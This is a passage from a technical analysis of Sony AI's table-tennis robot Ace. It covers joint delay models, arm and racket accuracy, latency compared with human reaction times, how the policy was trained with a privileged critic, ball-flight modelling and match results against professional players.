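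In *Robotic Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abelian and colleagues (2023) tested how simulating the wrong delay affects a robot's play. Their robot at Google DeepMind took an average of 71 ms to carry out an arm command, about twelve times as long as Ace. They trained policies in simulators with different delays, then had the robot return balls from a ball thrower, giving one point for touching the ball and another for landing it on the far side. Policies trained with the measured delays of the cameras and motors scored 1.83 out of 2. Those trained with half the measured delays scored 1.33, and scores were very low for policies trained with no delay, 20% of the measured delays or 150%.

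The robot was equally slow in all these tests, so the drop in score came from the mismatch with the simulator. But the results varied a lot between policies, and one trained without any delay still scored 1.54.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* why a varying delay is harder to handle than a constant one. With a constant delay, a program can estimate the robot's current state from the last measurement and the commands it has sent since. For Ace's arm, a delay of 5.8 ms spans about six commands. When the delay is random, it is unclear how old the program's information is or which commands have already taken effect.

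They solve this by holding back every measurement until the longest possible delay has passed, which makes the delay constant. In simulated movement tasks, this worked almost exactly as well as a constant delay of the same length, while a standard learning method that ignored the delay did about as badly as random actions. EtherCAT devices also give up a little speed to make the delay predictable when they receive a command early and wait until the agreed moment to act on it.

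A delay can cause problems even when it is constant. When Franceschi and colleagues tried to make their arm respond to contact forces, the 0.31 s delay made it unstable because each correction arrived after the situation had changed. Ace's arm has a much shorter delay, but it still can't respond to anything that happens in the last few milliseconds before a hit.

### A delay model for each joint

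Mukai and colleagues built the delay into the simulator with a separate model for each joint. Written as an equation in time, each model is

$$T_w^2\,\ddot y + 2\zeta T_w\,\dot y + y = u(t-\tau_d) + T_z\,\dot u(t-\tau_d).$$

$u$ is the commanded position, $y$ is the actual position, and each dot stands for a rate of change. The joint doesn't respond during the pure delay $\tau_d$. After that, $T_w$ sets how quickly it responds, and $T_z$ lets it respond to the command's speed as well as its position, which helps it catch up. If the damping ratio $\zeta$ is below 1, the joint is under-damped and on its own would swing back and forth around its target, while above 1 it is over-damped and approaches the target without swinging.

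When the command moves at a constant speed, the equation gives a total lag of

$$\tau_d + 2\zeta T_w - T_z.$$

For J2, the lag is 1 + 2 × 1.00 × 1.5 − 0 = 4 ms, which matches the shift of about 4 ms that Mukai and colleagues observed in a recording of this joint. The table gives the lag for all joints and the models' errors in a test on real strokes. One mrad is a thousandth of a radian.

| Joint | Pure delay (ms) | Total lag (ms) | Root-mean-square error | Largest error |
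|---|---|---|---|---|
| X slide | 1 | 5 | 0.016 mm | 0.094 mm |
| Y slide | 1 | 6 | 0.011 mm | 0.068 mm |
| J1 | 2 | 4 | 0.021 mrad | 0.22 mrad |
| J2 | 1 | 4 | 0.010 mrad | 0.082 mrad |
| J3 | 0 | about 4 | 0.82 mrad | 8.7 mrad |
| J4 | 2 | 5 | 0.017 mrad | 0.16 mrad |
| J5 | 1 | 4 | 0.008 mrad | 0.061 mrad |
| J6 | 3 | 4 | 0.018 mrad | 0.21 mrad |

For this test, the engineers recorded about 62 s of strokes against a human player. They gave the models the commanded positions and compared the predicted joint positions with the encoder readings, 1,000 times a second. Then they calculated the racket error that the average joint errors would cause in 1,000 random arm postures. It averaged 0.056 cm in position, about a seventh of the permitted error, and 0.0009 rad in orientation, about a third of the permitted error.

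J3 is by far the worst joint, with a typical error almost 40 times that of J1, the next worst of the rotating joints. An error in J3's angle turns the racket by the same angle, so J3's typical error of 0.82 mrad accounts for nearly all of the estimated 0.9 mrad error in the racket's rotation. At its worst moment, J3 was off by 8.7 mrad, almost three times the rotation target. With the racket 1.2 m from J3, as in the earlier example, this would also move the racket by about 1 cm. Averaging over 62 s hides such moments and includes slow movements between hits, when errors matter less.

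The description of J3 is also inconsistent. Mukai and colleagues write that J3 often experienced strong disturbances, which made it hard to tune and left it more "under-damped" than the other joints. But they list its damping ratio as 33.6, with an uncertainty of 10, which would make it extremely over-damped. Torrente and colleagues, who use the same models, also call them over-damped.

J3 lags about as much as the other joints, despite its value of 33.6. With the listed values, the left side of the equation describes a very slow response, over about 20 s, and a fast one, over about 4 ms. Because $T_z$ is also close to 20 s, its term almost exactly cancels the slow response and leaves the fast one. Strokes last well under a second, so the recordings contain little information about a 20 s response, which would explain the large uncertainty. Most likely, "under-damped" describes how the real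 joint vibrated, and 33.6 describes a fitted model that can't vibrate. That would also explain why this model has the largest errors.

Another result raises doubts about how small the errors are. In the fastest part of one recorded movement, the model's error for J2 was 12% of the tracking error. If J2 was turning at 2 rad/s, a lag of 4 ms would put it 8 mrad behind its command, and 12% of that is about 1 mrad. But the largest J2 error in the 62 s test was 0.082 mrad. Mukai and colleagues don't explain the difference, and both figures could describe the same motion only if J2 moved very slowly. If the models' error at top speed were 12% of the racket's 12.8 cm lag, it would be 1.5 cm, almost four times the target.

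The models also assume that each joint moves independently of the others. The engineers justify this by noting that the gears reduce the effect of the rest of the arm on each motor, and that the amplifiers correct deviations forcefully. The slides have no gears, so they depend on the amplifiers and their own large mass. This seems to be enough, since the models' largest errors for the slides are under a tenth of a millimetre.

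### What the motor encoders miss

All these errors come from comparing a model with readings from encoders on the motors, which can't detect a link that bends, a gear that twists under load, or a part that is slightly longer than designed. Mukai and colleagues report that the swing test showed almost no deviation from the planned path, and they specify that this is "at the motor encoder level".

Conti and colleagues also calculate the racket's position from the encoders, assuming that the links are rigid. They estimate that manufacturing tolerances, calibration errors and bending can put the real racket about 8 mm, 0.2 m/s and 0.7° away from the calculated state. The position error is twice its target, and the rotation error (0.012 rad) is four times its target. Both are about 14 times the average errors that Mukai and colleagues calculated from the joint models, although the comparison isn't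 entirely fair because Conti and colleagues describe possible errors rather than averages. The evidence shows Ace meeting its accuracy targets only at the motors, and the robot probably misses them at the racket in at least some strokes.

Much larger machines have the same problem. In *Flexibility-Aware Robotic Manipulation*, Barjini, Yaqubi and colleagues (2026) studied long hydraulic arms whose links bend so much that joint measurements no longer give the tool's position. They attached motion sensors along the links, calculated the bending from the readings, and checked the result with a laser tracker. Position errors of 1 to 2 cm remained on their two-link arm.

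Ace's links are much shorter and stiffer, but they accelerate much faster. The earlier formula for bending, $a/(2\pi f)^2$, gives a bend of 8 mm for an arm that accelerates at 100 m/s² and has a lowest natural frequency of 18 Hz. A 2 mm vibration at that frequency moves the racket at up to 0.2 m/s. Mukai and colleagues don't give the natural frequency of the whole arm, so it isn't clear how much of the 8 mm comes from bending.

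An orientation error of 0.7° would move the landing point of the 10 m/s shot described earlier by about 16 cm. Conti and colleagues found a similar error when they simulated real shots from the last ball measurement before the hit. Their predicted landing points were off by a median of 15 cm, compared with 37 cm for the standard model. They attribute most of the remaining error to their model of the contact between ball and racket, especially for hits far from the racket's centre. But the racket positions in this test came from the encoders, so any error caused by the arm bending was counted as an error of the contact model.

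The contact model includes a small neural network that learns corrections from real hits, and it may have learned to compensate for the average effect of bending. But it receives no information about the arm's posture or acceleration, so it can't adjust for how much each stroke bends the arm. Conti and colleagues suggest measuring the racket directly as an important next step.

### A hundred planned serves

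Serves are a demanding test of the simulated arm, because the robot can't correct its swing after the toss. The racket also has to cross the path of the falling ball at roughly a right angle, so a timing error that puts it slightly too far forward changes where on the racket the ball lands. In a rally, the ball flies towards the racket, and the same error mostly makes them meet sooner.

Torrente and colleagues therefore use the joint models to plan serves. Their program chooses commands so that the racket's predicted position and angle, rather than the commanded ones, are within 5 mm and 0.5° of the desired values when it meets the ball. The angle tolerance is about three times the 0.003 rad target, which again suggests that the target is stricter than necessary.

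The test of 100 planned serves mentioned earlier covered four goals, with 25 serves for each. All 100 serves succeeded in simulation, but only 54 worked on the real robot. The researchers compared recordings of the other 46 with the simulations and assigned a cause to each failure.

| Goal | Worked | Failed: toss | Failed: calibration | Failed: physics and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land at a chosen corner | 15 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
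| Topspin and speed | 14 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Backspin | 12 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sidespin | 13 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 54 | 16 | 13 | 17 |

The arm was usually close to the right place. The racket missed the ball completely in only four serves, while in 25 the ball missed the table when it should have made its first bounce. In the 17 failures due to physics and simulation, the ball drifted from its simulated path after touching the racket or the table.

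The 13 calibration failures are the most relevant to the arm's precision. Torrente and colleagues name small errors in the model of the arm, bending links and variation in the toss as possible causes. Six of the 13 occurred in the serves planned for topspin and speed, and only one in the serves aimed at a corner. This would be expected if harder swings bend the arm more, but there are too few failures to rule out chance.

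The 15 successful serves aimed at a corner landed an average of 30 cm from it, compared with 17 cm for all 25 in simulation. This error comes from the toss, the contact and the flight as well as the arm.

Ace uses only tested serves in matches, where a 54% success rate would be far too low. The team first tries each new serve on the real robot, and expert players judge whether it is difficult enough to return. This testing helps because the arm's errors are repeatable. If a link bends by 5 mm in a particular swing, it will bend by about the same amount the next time, so a serve that worked despite the error will probably work again. Ace can't test its strokes beforehand in a rally, so any error that the simulator leaves out directly affects the shot.

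## The delay from camera to racket

Ace can correct its stroke while the ball is in the air, but each correction comes after a short delay. Sony AI puts the robot's end-to-end latency, the delay from sensing to movement, at 20.2 ms, compared with roughly 230 ms for elite human players. The gap is much smaller in practice, because human players start to react before their opponent has hit the ball.

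### Adding up the 20.2 ms

Perception takes 10.2 ms of the total, which leaves 10 ms to get from the ball's position to a moving racket. The arm's delay accounts for just under 6 ms of that, so about 4 ms remain for the policy's calculation and for transferring data. The calculation is probably short, because a network with 4.5 million weights needs about nine million arithmetic operations to choose an action, and an ordinary processor can do those in about a millisecond.

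These numbers come from different documents and probably from different versions of the robot. Sony AI published both latencies with the *Nature* paper about the 2025 robot, whereas Mukai and colleagues describe the arm that beat professionals in 2026. Sony AI doesn't say where the 20.2 ms ends. If it ends when the motors receive their command, most of the arm's delay has to be added, and the total is about 24 ms. The faster ball detection of 2026 would have reduced either total by about 1.5 ms.

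The 20.2 ms total probably also leaves out the wait for the next picture, which the cameras take up to 5 ms after an opponent's hit, or 2.5 ms on average. Measuring the ball's new velocity requires a second picture, 5 ms later. On average, the arm can therefore start responding to the new direction 2.5 + 5 + 20.2 ≈ 28 ms after the hit. If the policy uses five pictures to get a better estimate, the response starts after about 43 ms.

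With a slow camera, this wait can be longer than all of Ace's other delays together. In *Egocentric Event-Based Vision for Ping Pong Ball Trajectory Prediction*, Alberico, Cannici and colleagues (2025) used an event camera on smart glasses to predict the ball's path from the player's point of view. They calculate that a camera taking 30 pictures a second can need up to 66 ms for perception, before any computing. Under ideal conditions, their event camera system needs at most 4.5 ms for perception and computing together.

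### Where the 230 ms comes from

Sony AI doesn't name a source for the human figure, but the figure closely matches a result from Hülsdünker, Ostermann and Mierau (2019), in *The Speed of Neural Visual Motion Perception and Processing*. They tested 37 young players at international training camps. The players were 13.5 years old on average and trained about 19 hours a week. Each player sat in a dark room with their chin on a rest and watched a pattern on a screen. When the pattern started to move, they pressed a button with the index finger of their playing hand. The pauses between movements varied randomly from 2 to 6 s so that players couldn't predict the next one.

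Players pressed the button an average of 232 ms after a fast pattern started moving and 258 ms after a slow one did. With the fast pattern, the forearm muscle became active after 181 ms and the finger took another 51 ms to press the button, so most of the delay is in the eyes and brain. Differences in how quickly the players' brains processed visual motion explained about 83% of the variation in their reaction times to the fast pattern.

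If this is Sony AI's source, the 230 ms is a reaction time for teenagers pressing a button. It could be too low for a match, because players have to choose a stroke, which takes longer than giving the only possible response. It could also be too high, because the researchers deliberately prevented anticipation, which table tennis players rely on.

### What players see before the hit

A player who waited 230 ms before responding to a ball that takes 250 ms to arrive would have 20 ms left for the stroke. Even a block at 5 m/s would need an average acceleration of 250 m/s², about 25 times that of gravity. Professionals return such balls, so they must start preparing before the opponent hits the ball or very soon after.

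According to *Static and dynamic resting-state brain activity patterns of table tennis players*, a brain-imaging study, players watch the opponent's hand and the angle of the racket as well as the ball. Alberico and colleagues tracked where several players looked during games and found that they mostly watched the ball. The two findings are compatible because the ball is next to the racket when it is hit.

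Suppose a player can tell 150 ms before the hit, from the opponent's swing, where the ball will go. With a reaction time of 230 ms, the player starts moving 80 ms after the hit. Ace starts after about 28 ms, so it is about three times as fast instead of eleven. If the player reads the swing correctly and early enough, Ace's lead disappears. If the player misreads the swing, or the ball clips the net, the player again needs the full 230 ms or more to react.

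Ace probably doesn't anticipate in this way. Torrente and colleagues mention that its cameras can track the opponent's body and racket, but Sony AI describes a rally policy that uses the ball's position and spin.

Miu Hirano told Sony AI that it is hard to predict where Ace will send the ball, because the robot moves into place quickly and stops before it hits. She said the same of strong human players, few of whom hit while moving. A human player may therefore have to rely on reaction alone more often against Ace, which would make the eleven-to-one ratio more accurate.

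### A fast ball and an average one

Mukai and colleagues cite a study of matches between top players, in which the time from the opponent's hit to the player's own averaged 0.66 s, with a standard deviation of 0.19 s. The table compares this average with a fast ball's flight of 0.25 s. The assumed starting speeds are 20 m/s for the fast ball and 10 m/s for the average one, and the calculation includes air drag but not the bounce.

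| | 0.25 s flight | 0.66 s wait |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time lost to a 20.2 ms delay | 8% | 3% |
| Share lost to a 230 ms delay | 92% | 35% |
| Distance the ball travels in 20.2 ms | 0.4 m | 0.2 m |
| Distance the ball travels in 230 ms | 3.6 m | 2.0 m |
| Time left after 20.2 ms | 230 ms | 640 ms |
| Time left after 230 ms | 20 ms | 430 ms |

For an average shot, even a player who doesn't anticipate has 430 ms left, enough for a good stroke. Ace's short delay matters most for fast balls and unexpected ones.

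### Is the arm a tighter limit than the delay?

The delay reduces how far the sliding base can move the arm before the ball arrives. On a fast shot, 230 ms remain after the delay, and a slide that accelerates at 2 G and then brakes can move the arm 26 cm in that time. With no delay, it would have 250 ms and could move the arm 31 cm. Sony AI raised the acceleration of the sideways slide to 2.5 G, which increased its range in 230 ms to 32 cm, slightly more than it could cover at 2 G with no delay at all. Cutting 1.5 ms from ball detection added only about 4 mm.

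The swing leads to a similar conclusion. In the earlier run-up example, the racket accelerated at 106 m/s² and reached 20 m/s in 190 ms. That fits into 230 ms only if the arm is already in its waiting position. If each player's shot takes 250 ms, Ace has to hit every 500 ms, but its full stroke cycle takes 800 ms. Removing 20 ms of delay would barely reduce that 300 ms shortfall, so Ace has to use shorter strokes at that pace.

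Sony AI's changes to the training also suggest that movement was the bigger problem. As the training shots approached professional level, the robot had less time to respond, so the team added a reward for getting into position early. It depends on the arm's dexterity at the hit, meaning how freely it can move the racket from its posture. Roughly, the description amounts to

$$r \propto D\,\frac{\Delta t}{\Delta b},$$

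where $D$ is the dexterity, $\Delta t$ the time between the bounce and the hit, and $\Delta b$ the distance the base moves in that time. The policy earns most if the base has nearly arrived when the ball bounces and the arm still has time for a good stroke. This may be the behaviour Hirano noticed.

The delay matters more for late corrections. Suppose new information about the ball becomes available 40 ms before the hit, and the arm can accelerate the racket off its planned path at 100 m/s². With no delay, it could shift the racket by ½ × 100 × 0.04² = 0.08 m (8 cm). With a delay of 20.2 ms, it has only about half the time, and the shift drops to about 2 cm. Ace often needs such corrections because it tends to hit the ball soon after the bounce. Sony AI also credits the short delay for Ace's quick reactions to balls that touch the net.

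The arm's speed mostly determines which balls Ace can reach, while the delay determines how late it can still correct a mistake. For ordinary fast shots, the arm's speed limits Ace more than the delay does.

### Commands and decisions

The 1 kHz control cycle that Sony AI gives for Ace is the rate of its motor commands, and the policy may make decisions less often. The cameras deliver a new ball position only every 5 ms, so most commands can't be based on a new position.

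When Ace serves, one decision can produce many commands. Torrente and colleagues' planner divides each striking motion into 32 pieces and sets a single value of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, for each piece. A program then calculates the positions within each piece. If the motion lasts 0.8 s, each piece covers 25 ms and produces 25 commands. The rally policy may work similarly, but Sony AI's posts don't give its decision interval.

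The interval between decisions matters because new information has to wait for the next one. If the policy decided every 20 ms, that wait would average 10 ms and could reach 20 ms. The 4 ms left over in the earlier sum is too short to include that average wait, so 20.2 ms would then be the shortest delay rather than the average.

The serve planner would be too slow for a rally. It typically takes 10 to 20 ms to find one motion, so replanning after each new measurement could double Ace's total delay. With a neural network, the slow computation happens during training, before the rally starts.

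### Learning to act on late measurements

Ace's rally policy receives ball positions that are about 10 ms old and slightly wrong, along with spin estimates that can be off by 9% or more. Sony AI trained it to handle such data by giving better information to a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. Training adjusts the policy's weights to favor actions with high estimates. In simulation, the policy receives only what the real sensors would provide, while the critic receives the true state of the ball and the robot, which is why Sony AI calls it a privileged critic.

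In simplified form, the training looks for policy weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,\ \pi_\theta(o))\,\big],$$

where $s$ is the true state, $o$ the late and noisy measurements, $\pi_\theta(o)$ the action the policy chooses from them, and $Q$ the critic's estimate of future reward. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many simulated shots.

If the latest measurement of a ball moving at 20 m/s is 10 ms old, the ball is now 20 cm past the measured position. The critic rates each action using the ball's true position, so the policy gets a low rating if it aims as if the ball were still at the measured one. Over many shots, the policy learns to aim ahead by the right amount without anyone programming the correction. As with the arm's delay, it learns to correct for one particular delay, so the team presumably had to retrain it when ball detection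 became faster.

Random errors are harder to correct because their direction is unpredictable. If the measured spin is 600 rad/s, the true spin might be 550 or 650, and each would require a slightly different racket angle. The policy has to use one angle for all these cases, and training favours the one with the best average result. If a slightly low shot hits the net but a slightly high one still lands on the table, the policy should learn to aim a little high.

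Peter Dürr told Sony AI that he didn't believe in this approach until he saw results from internal experiments. *HITTER* (2025) describes a humanoid table tennis robot trained in a similar way. Its critic receives the positions of the robot's body parts, which the policy doesn't receive.

Only the policy runs during a match, so the critic can be large without slowing the robot down. In the 2026 version, the critic has about 51.5 million weights, more than eleven times as many as the policy.

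### When the simulated ball flies differently

Even the privileged critic gets its information only from the simulator, so it can't correct the simulator's errors, such as overestimating the drag on very fast smashes.

Conti and colleagues found that the drag coefficient depends on both the ball's speed and its spin. It is about 0.55 for slow balls but 0.47 for a ball without spin at 17.5 m/s. At that speed, it rises to 0.51 with about 440 rad/s of spin and falls to 0.37 with about 735 rad/s. A simulator that used 0.55 for the ball spinning at 735 rad/s would decelerate it at 47 m/s² instead of 32 m/s². The model behind the *Nature* results already varied the Magnus coefficient with speed but apparently kept the drag coefficient constant.

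Suppose a policy is trained to smash in a simulator that uses a drag coefficient of 0.55 at all speeds. It hits a ball without spin at 20 m/s, from 1.5 m behind the table and 0.3 m above its surface, and the simulated ball lands 10 cm inside the far end line. If the true coefficient is 0.47, the same stroke would send a real ball 13 cm further, so it would miss the table by about 3 cm.

The same error affects Ace's timing when it receives a smash. A ball that starts at 20 m/s takes 0.25 s to travel 3.8 m if the drag coefficient is 0.47, but 0.262 s if it is 0.55. A policy that estimated the arrival time at the start of the flight would swing 12 ms late, which is more than half of Ace's end-to-end latency. By then the ball, moving at 12 m/s, would be about 14 cm past the expected point. The error shrinks as new measurements come in, to about 2 cm with 100 ms of flight left.

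Conti and colleagues have few measurements of very fast balls, so above 17.5 m/s they extend the trend from lower speeds. They argue that small drag errors matter little at those speeds because the flights are short. The smash example supports this as long as the errors are small. A drag error of 0.08 moved the landing point by 13 cm, so an error of 0.02 would move it by about 3 cm.

The new flight model reduced the median error along a flight from 9.7 mm with the *Nature* model to 8.1 mm. The improvement was larger for harder shots, with the error falling by 28% at the 75th percentile. The updated bounce model accounts for the ball's thin shell buckling when it lands hard. In this model, the ball keeps a fraction $0.98 - 0.02\,|v_z|$ of its vertical speed, where $v_z$ is its vertical velocity at landing in metres per second. It therefore keeps 92% at 3 m/s and 86% at 6 m/s.

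Contact with the racket remains the largest source of error, especially far from the racket's centre. The new model roughly halved the errors in the ball's speed and spin after the hit, but a quarter of the predicted landing points are still off by more than about 25 cm. Between 5 and 8 cm from the centre, the ball can hit the raised logo on the rubber, and further out it can hit the edge. Ace's policy doesn't control where on the racket it hits the ball, so a small timing error can also move the contact to where the simulator is least reliable.

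According to Sony AI, more accurate sensors gave the team cleaner data for the physics models, and better models produced a stronger robot. That robot could then play faster rallies, which provided data on faster balls with heavier spin to improve the models further.

### Forecasts learned from real balls

Bi and colleagues instead forecast the ball's flight with a network that has no physics built in. It takes the last 12 positions and spins, which span 55 ms, and predicts the ball's position, velocity and spin at 60 moments from 5 to 300 ms ahead. It calculates all 60 at once, so an error in one prediction doesn't feed into the next. They trained it on about 100,000 real flights, roughly half from matches between people and half from a ball cannon.

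This network raised the number of professional shots returned from 81 to 117 in the test described earlier, with forecasts about 120 ms ahead. The table of returned shots also includes a second policy, which received forecasts about 175 ms ahead, and two more sets of recordings.

| Recorded shots | 120 ms, physics | 120 ms, network | 175 ms, physics | 175 ms, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 by professionals | 81 | 117 | 75 | 92 |
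| 200 by university players | 80 | 146 | 86 | 125 |
| 100 serves | 68 | 76 | 67 | 68 |

With the network, the shorter forecast was better in every group. A robot with a short delay needs less warning and can rely on such forecasts, so low latency also helps accuracy. The returns were also faster and had more spin. For rally shots with the shorter forecast, the network roughly doubled the estimated chance of winning the point.

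The comparison probably overstates the network's advantage, because the physics model was simple. In the simulator, Bi and colleagues fixed the drag coefficient at 0.4 and the fraction of vertical speed kept at the bounce at 0.9. Almost all of the drag coefficients that Conti and colleagues measured were higher than 0.4. Some of the 36 extra returns against professionals may therefore come from correcting these two numbers. A fairer test would compare the network with the models that Conti and colleagues fitted to Ace's matches.

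## What the matches show about Ace's advantages

In every published match, opponents faced the complete robot, never a version with the spin sensors switched off or an extra delay added. The scores therefore show how strong Ace is, but not which part made it strong. Individual shots and serves give better clues about that.

### The results

In April 2025, Ace played five elite players and two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, in Tokyo. It won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both matches against the professionals. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's article *AI robot developed by "Sony AI" defeats table tennis players* (2026) adds that Ace won 7 of 13 games against the elite players and 1 of 7 against the professionals. Two best-of-three matches can have at most six games, so the matches against the professionals must have used a longer format.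 The count fits best of five, with Ace losing 3–0 and 3–1.

Five elite players probably took part that month, although Torrente and colleagues list six. Nature Asia and Sony AI both give the number as five, and Sony AI's project page names five elite players who took part. The page also mentions assessments in April 2025, so the sixth player may have appeared only in those.

The rules are not entirely clear either. According to Nature Asia, the April matches followed the rules of the Japanese professional league, while Sony AI says they followed the international rules. Under the international rules, a game tied at 10–10 continues until one player leads by two points. Several games in 2026 ended 11–10, so those matches probably used league scoring. Mukai and colleagues also note that players never changed ends, for safety.

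In December 2025, Ace played four new opponents. According to Sony AI, it beat both of the elite players and one of the two professionals, its first match win against a professional. At least two other elite players who took part that month had faced Ace before, but Sony AI's announcement doesn't include their results. Those results would have been especially useful because these players had already had a chance to look for Ace's weaknesses.

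The fullest record is from spring 2026, when Sony AI published the score of every game Ace played against professionals. All matches were best of three. The table adds up the scores from Ace's side.

| Date | Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches | Games | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February* | Takako Nagao (F) | 195 | 3–0 | 6–0 | 66–41 |
| 26 February* | Maki Shiomi (F) | 32 | 3–1 | 7–3 | 103–72 |
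| 4 March* | Daito Ono (M) | 296 | 0–3 | 0–6 | 39–66 |
| 18 March* | Maki Shiomi (F) | 32 | 2–0 | 4–0 | 44–23 |
| 18 March* | Shunsuke Okano (M) | 179 | 2–0 | 4–0 | 44–13 |
| 25 March | Miyuu Kihara (F) | 13 | 3–0 | 6–1 | 72–34 |
| 25 March | Tonin Ryuzaki (M) | 99 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 65–54 |
| 25 March | Fumiya Igarashi (M) | 211 | 1–1 | 3–2 | 48–45 |
| 21 April | Miu Hirano (F) | 5 | 2–0 | 4–0 | 44–19 |

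The asterisks mark internal sessions without external umpires. Ace won 10 of 14 matches there and 7 of 10 in the other sessions, so the lack of external umpires doesn't seem to have helped it.

Sony AI's table lists nine sessions that spring against eight professionals, because Shiomi came twice. Ace beat seven of the eight at least once, though Ryuzaki won two of his three matches against it. Mukai and colleagues cite this table but write that Ace played nine professionals and defeated eight.

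### How strong Ace is

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches but only 59% of the points. A small advantage in points becomes a large one in matches. Suppose Ace wins each point with probability $p$ and the game ends at 11 even after 10–10. Its chance of winning a game is then its chance of winning at least 11 points out of 21, and its chance of winning a best-of-three match follows from that:

$$P_{\text{game}} = \sum_{k=11}^{21}\binom{21}{k}p^k(1-p)^{21-k}, \qquad P_{\text{match}} = P_{\text{game}}^2\,(3-2P_{\text{game}}).$$

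If Ace had a probability $p = 0.55$ of winning each point, it would win about 68% of games and 76% of matches.

A few matches are weak evidence about $p$. A robot with a one-in-three chance of winning each match would win three or more out of five about a fifth of the time, so the April 2025 result against elite players shows little more than that Ace could compete at that level. Its improvement against professionals, from winning 1 of 7 games to winning 37 of 53, is harder to explain by luck. But the opponents were different, and one of the spring players, Ono, won all six of his games.

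In the spring, Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women, taking 64% of the points, and 4 of 10 against men, taking 52%.

Hirano told Sony AI that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She said it makes no mistakes in a steady rally, but a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. The results fit this explanation better than they fit her estimate of 50th. Ono, who was 357th in the world in April 2026, beat Ace three times. Igarashi, who was 223rd, won one match and lost one. Ace beat Okano, who was 193rd, but a player ranked 50th would normally do better against these three overall.

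The estimate for women is more plausible, but nobody has tested it. Kihara, the highest-ranked woman Ace has beaten, was 26th at the time, and Hirano was 31st. Ace beat both so clearly that the matches can't show how much stronger an opponent would have to be to beat it.

Ace's results against men also don't follow the rankings. The man with the lowest ranking won every game, and the one with the highest current ranking lost to Ace 11–5, 11–5, 11–0 and 11–3. Playing style probably matters a great deal. Guilherme Maeda, who leads Ace's serve design, told Sony AI that each new opponent plays differently and can reveal flaws earlier ones did not.

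### Returning heavy spin

Sony AI reports that in April 2025 Ace consistently returned over 75% of shots with spins of up to 450 rad/s. A robot that ignored spin could not do that. In the earlier example, a spin error of 54 rad/s moved the return by about 15 cm at the net, so at the same rate an error of 450 rad/s would move it by more than a metre.

Ace must therefore have estimated the spin fairly well, but the return rate doesn't prove that it needed the event cameras to do so. The policy also receives the ball's positions, and Tebbe and colleagues' robot estimated spin from the ball's flight alone, although that probably wouldn't be enough against elite players. Measuring how much the event cameras add would require comparing Ace's return rate with and without them, but Hu and colleagues compare only the spin estimates.

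The 75% figure also leaves out the hardest shots, because professional players can produce spin far above 450 rad/s. Sony AI found that Ace's opponents in spring 2026 generated substantially more spin than those in April 2025, at similar ball speeds. This suggests that professionals differ from elite players more in spin than in speed.

Serves may be better evidence for the value of spin sensing. In April 2025, the elite players' serves won eight direct points, where the receiver fails to make a legal return, and Ace's serves won 16. Good servers disguise their spin by making different strokes look alike, which can fool an opponent who reads the stroke. Ace measures the spin from the ball's logo, so the disguise shouldn't affect it. Ace's quick reactions would also help, but a serve is slow compared with a smash, and judging its spin is usually the harder part of returning it.

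### Balls that clip the net

A ball that touches the net during a rally and lands on the other side is still in play, but the contact changes its speed and direction. The receiver can't predict this change from the opponent's swing, so returning the ball is a good test of reaction time.

AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) includes a film from the *Nature* article in which Ace changes its swing after the ball hits the net. Suppose the ball is then 1.5 m from the racket and moving at 6 m/s, so it arrives in 250 ms. Ace starts to respond about 28 ms after the ball touches the net, on average. The remaining 222 ms is enough for a slide accelerating at 2 G to move the arm 24 cm and stop. A person with a reaction time of 230 ms would have 20 ms left to move.

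Sony AI reasonably credits these returns to Ace's short delay, but the arm's speed also matters, since a slow arm would miss the ball even if its commands arrived on time. The returns also show that the policy responds to new measurements instead of finishing a stroke it has already planned. Sony AI says such balls are rare and hard to simulate, so Ace probably had little practice with them.

The evidence is limited, however. A film shows that Ace can return a net ball, but not how often it does. Comparing Ace with a person would require counts of the net balls each reached and missed.

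### The speed of the arm

Ace's fastest shot in April 2025 left the racket at 16.4 m/s, according to JST, and the fastest ball it returned was moving at 19.6 m/s, so it was winning games without hitting harder than its opponents.

The arm's top speed is unlikely to have been the reason. In the racket model of Conti and colleagues, if the ball arrives at speed $v_b$ and meets a racket moving straight towards it at $v_r$, it leaves at

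$$v' = v_r + e\,(v_r+v_b), \qquad e = 0.878 - 0.020\,(v_r+v_b),$$

with speeds in metres per second. If the ball arrives at 8 m/s, the racket needs to move at only 7.6 m/s to return it at 16.4 m/s. A flat hit at the design speed of 20 m/s would send the ball off at about 29 m/s, if the fit still holds for such a hard impact.

Ace can rarely use all of its speed that way. A topspin stroke moves the racket largely along its own face, so much of the speed goes into spin. A flat, very fast shot flies past the end of the table unless the player hits it from high above the net. Even so, the fastest shot was probably limited more by what the policy had learned to attempt, and how long a swing it had time for, than by the motors.

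The 19.6 m/s return is a single maximum, so it shows only that Ace could get its racket to a very fast ball at least once. An occasional return like this can happen because the ball comes straight at the racket. The return rate at each ball speed would be better evidence of how well Ace handles fast balls.

The replay test by Bi and colleagues helps to separate reaching the ball from hitting it well. Of 200 professional shots, the policy touched 136 with forecasts from simple physics and 170 with the forecasting network. The number it touched but failed to return hardly changed, from 55 to 53. So the robot has misjudged some of the balls that seem to be out of the arm's reach. However, the test replayed recorded shots with a policy from a separate experiment, so the proportions in Ace's matches may be different.

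By 2026, Ace was hitting about as fast as its professional opponents. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, told Sony AI that the April 2025 version was not yet hitting as hard or with as much spin as people, "but now it is." The spring measurements support him on speed but not fully on spin, because Ace still could not match the professionals' highest spins. Sony AI sees adding spin as a way to improve Ace further.

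### What the serves reveal

Ace's serve depends less on its cameras than any other part of its game, because the arm replays a planned movement without correcting it. A point won directly from a serve is therefore evidence of an advantage in the arm and the planning more than in fast perception.

Torrente and colleagues report a top serve speed of 6.7 m/s and a maximum spin of 550 rad/s, and give the number of direct points in each session. They publish the share of points Ace won on its own serve only as a running range over all sessions so far, but the ranges are narrow enough to recover the counts. For example, the range after December 2025, 48.1% to 57.2% over 450 serves, fits only 237 points won. The range after February fits 306 points from 575 serves, so Ace won 69 of the 125 points in between. The last column comes from this calculation.

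| Session | Ace's serves | Direct points | Points won when serving |
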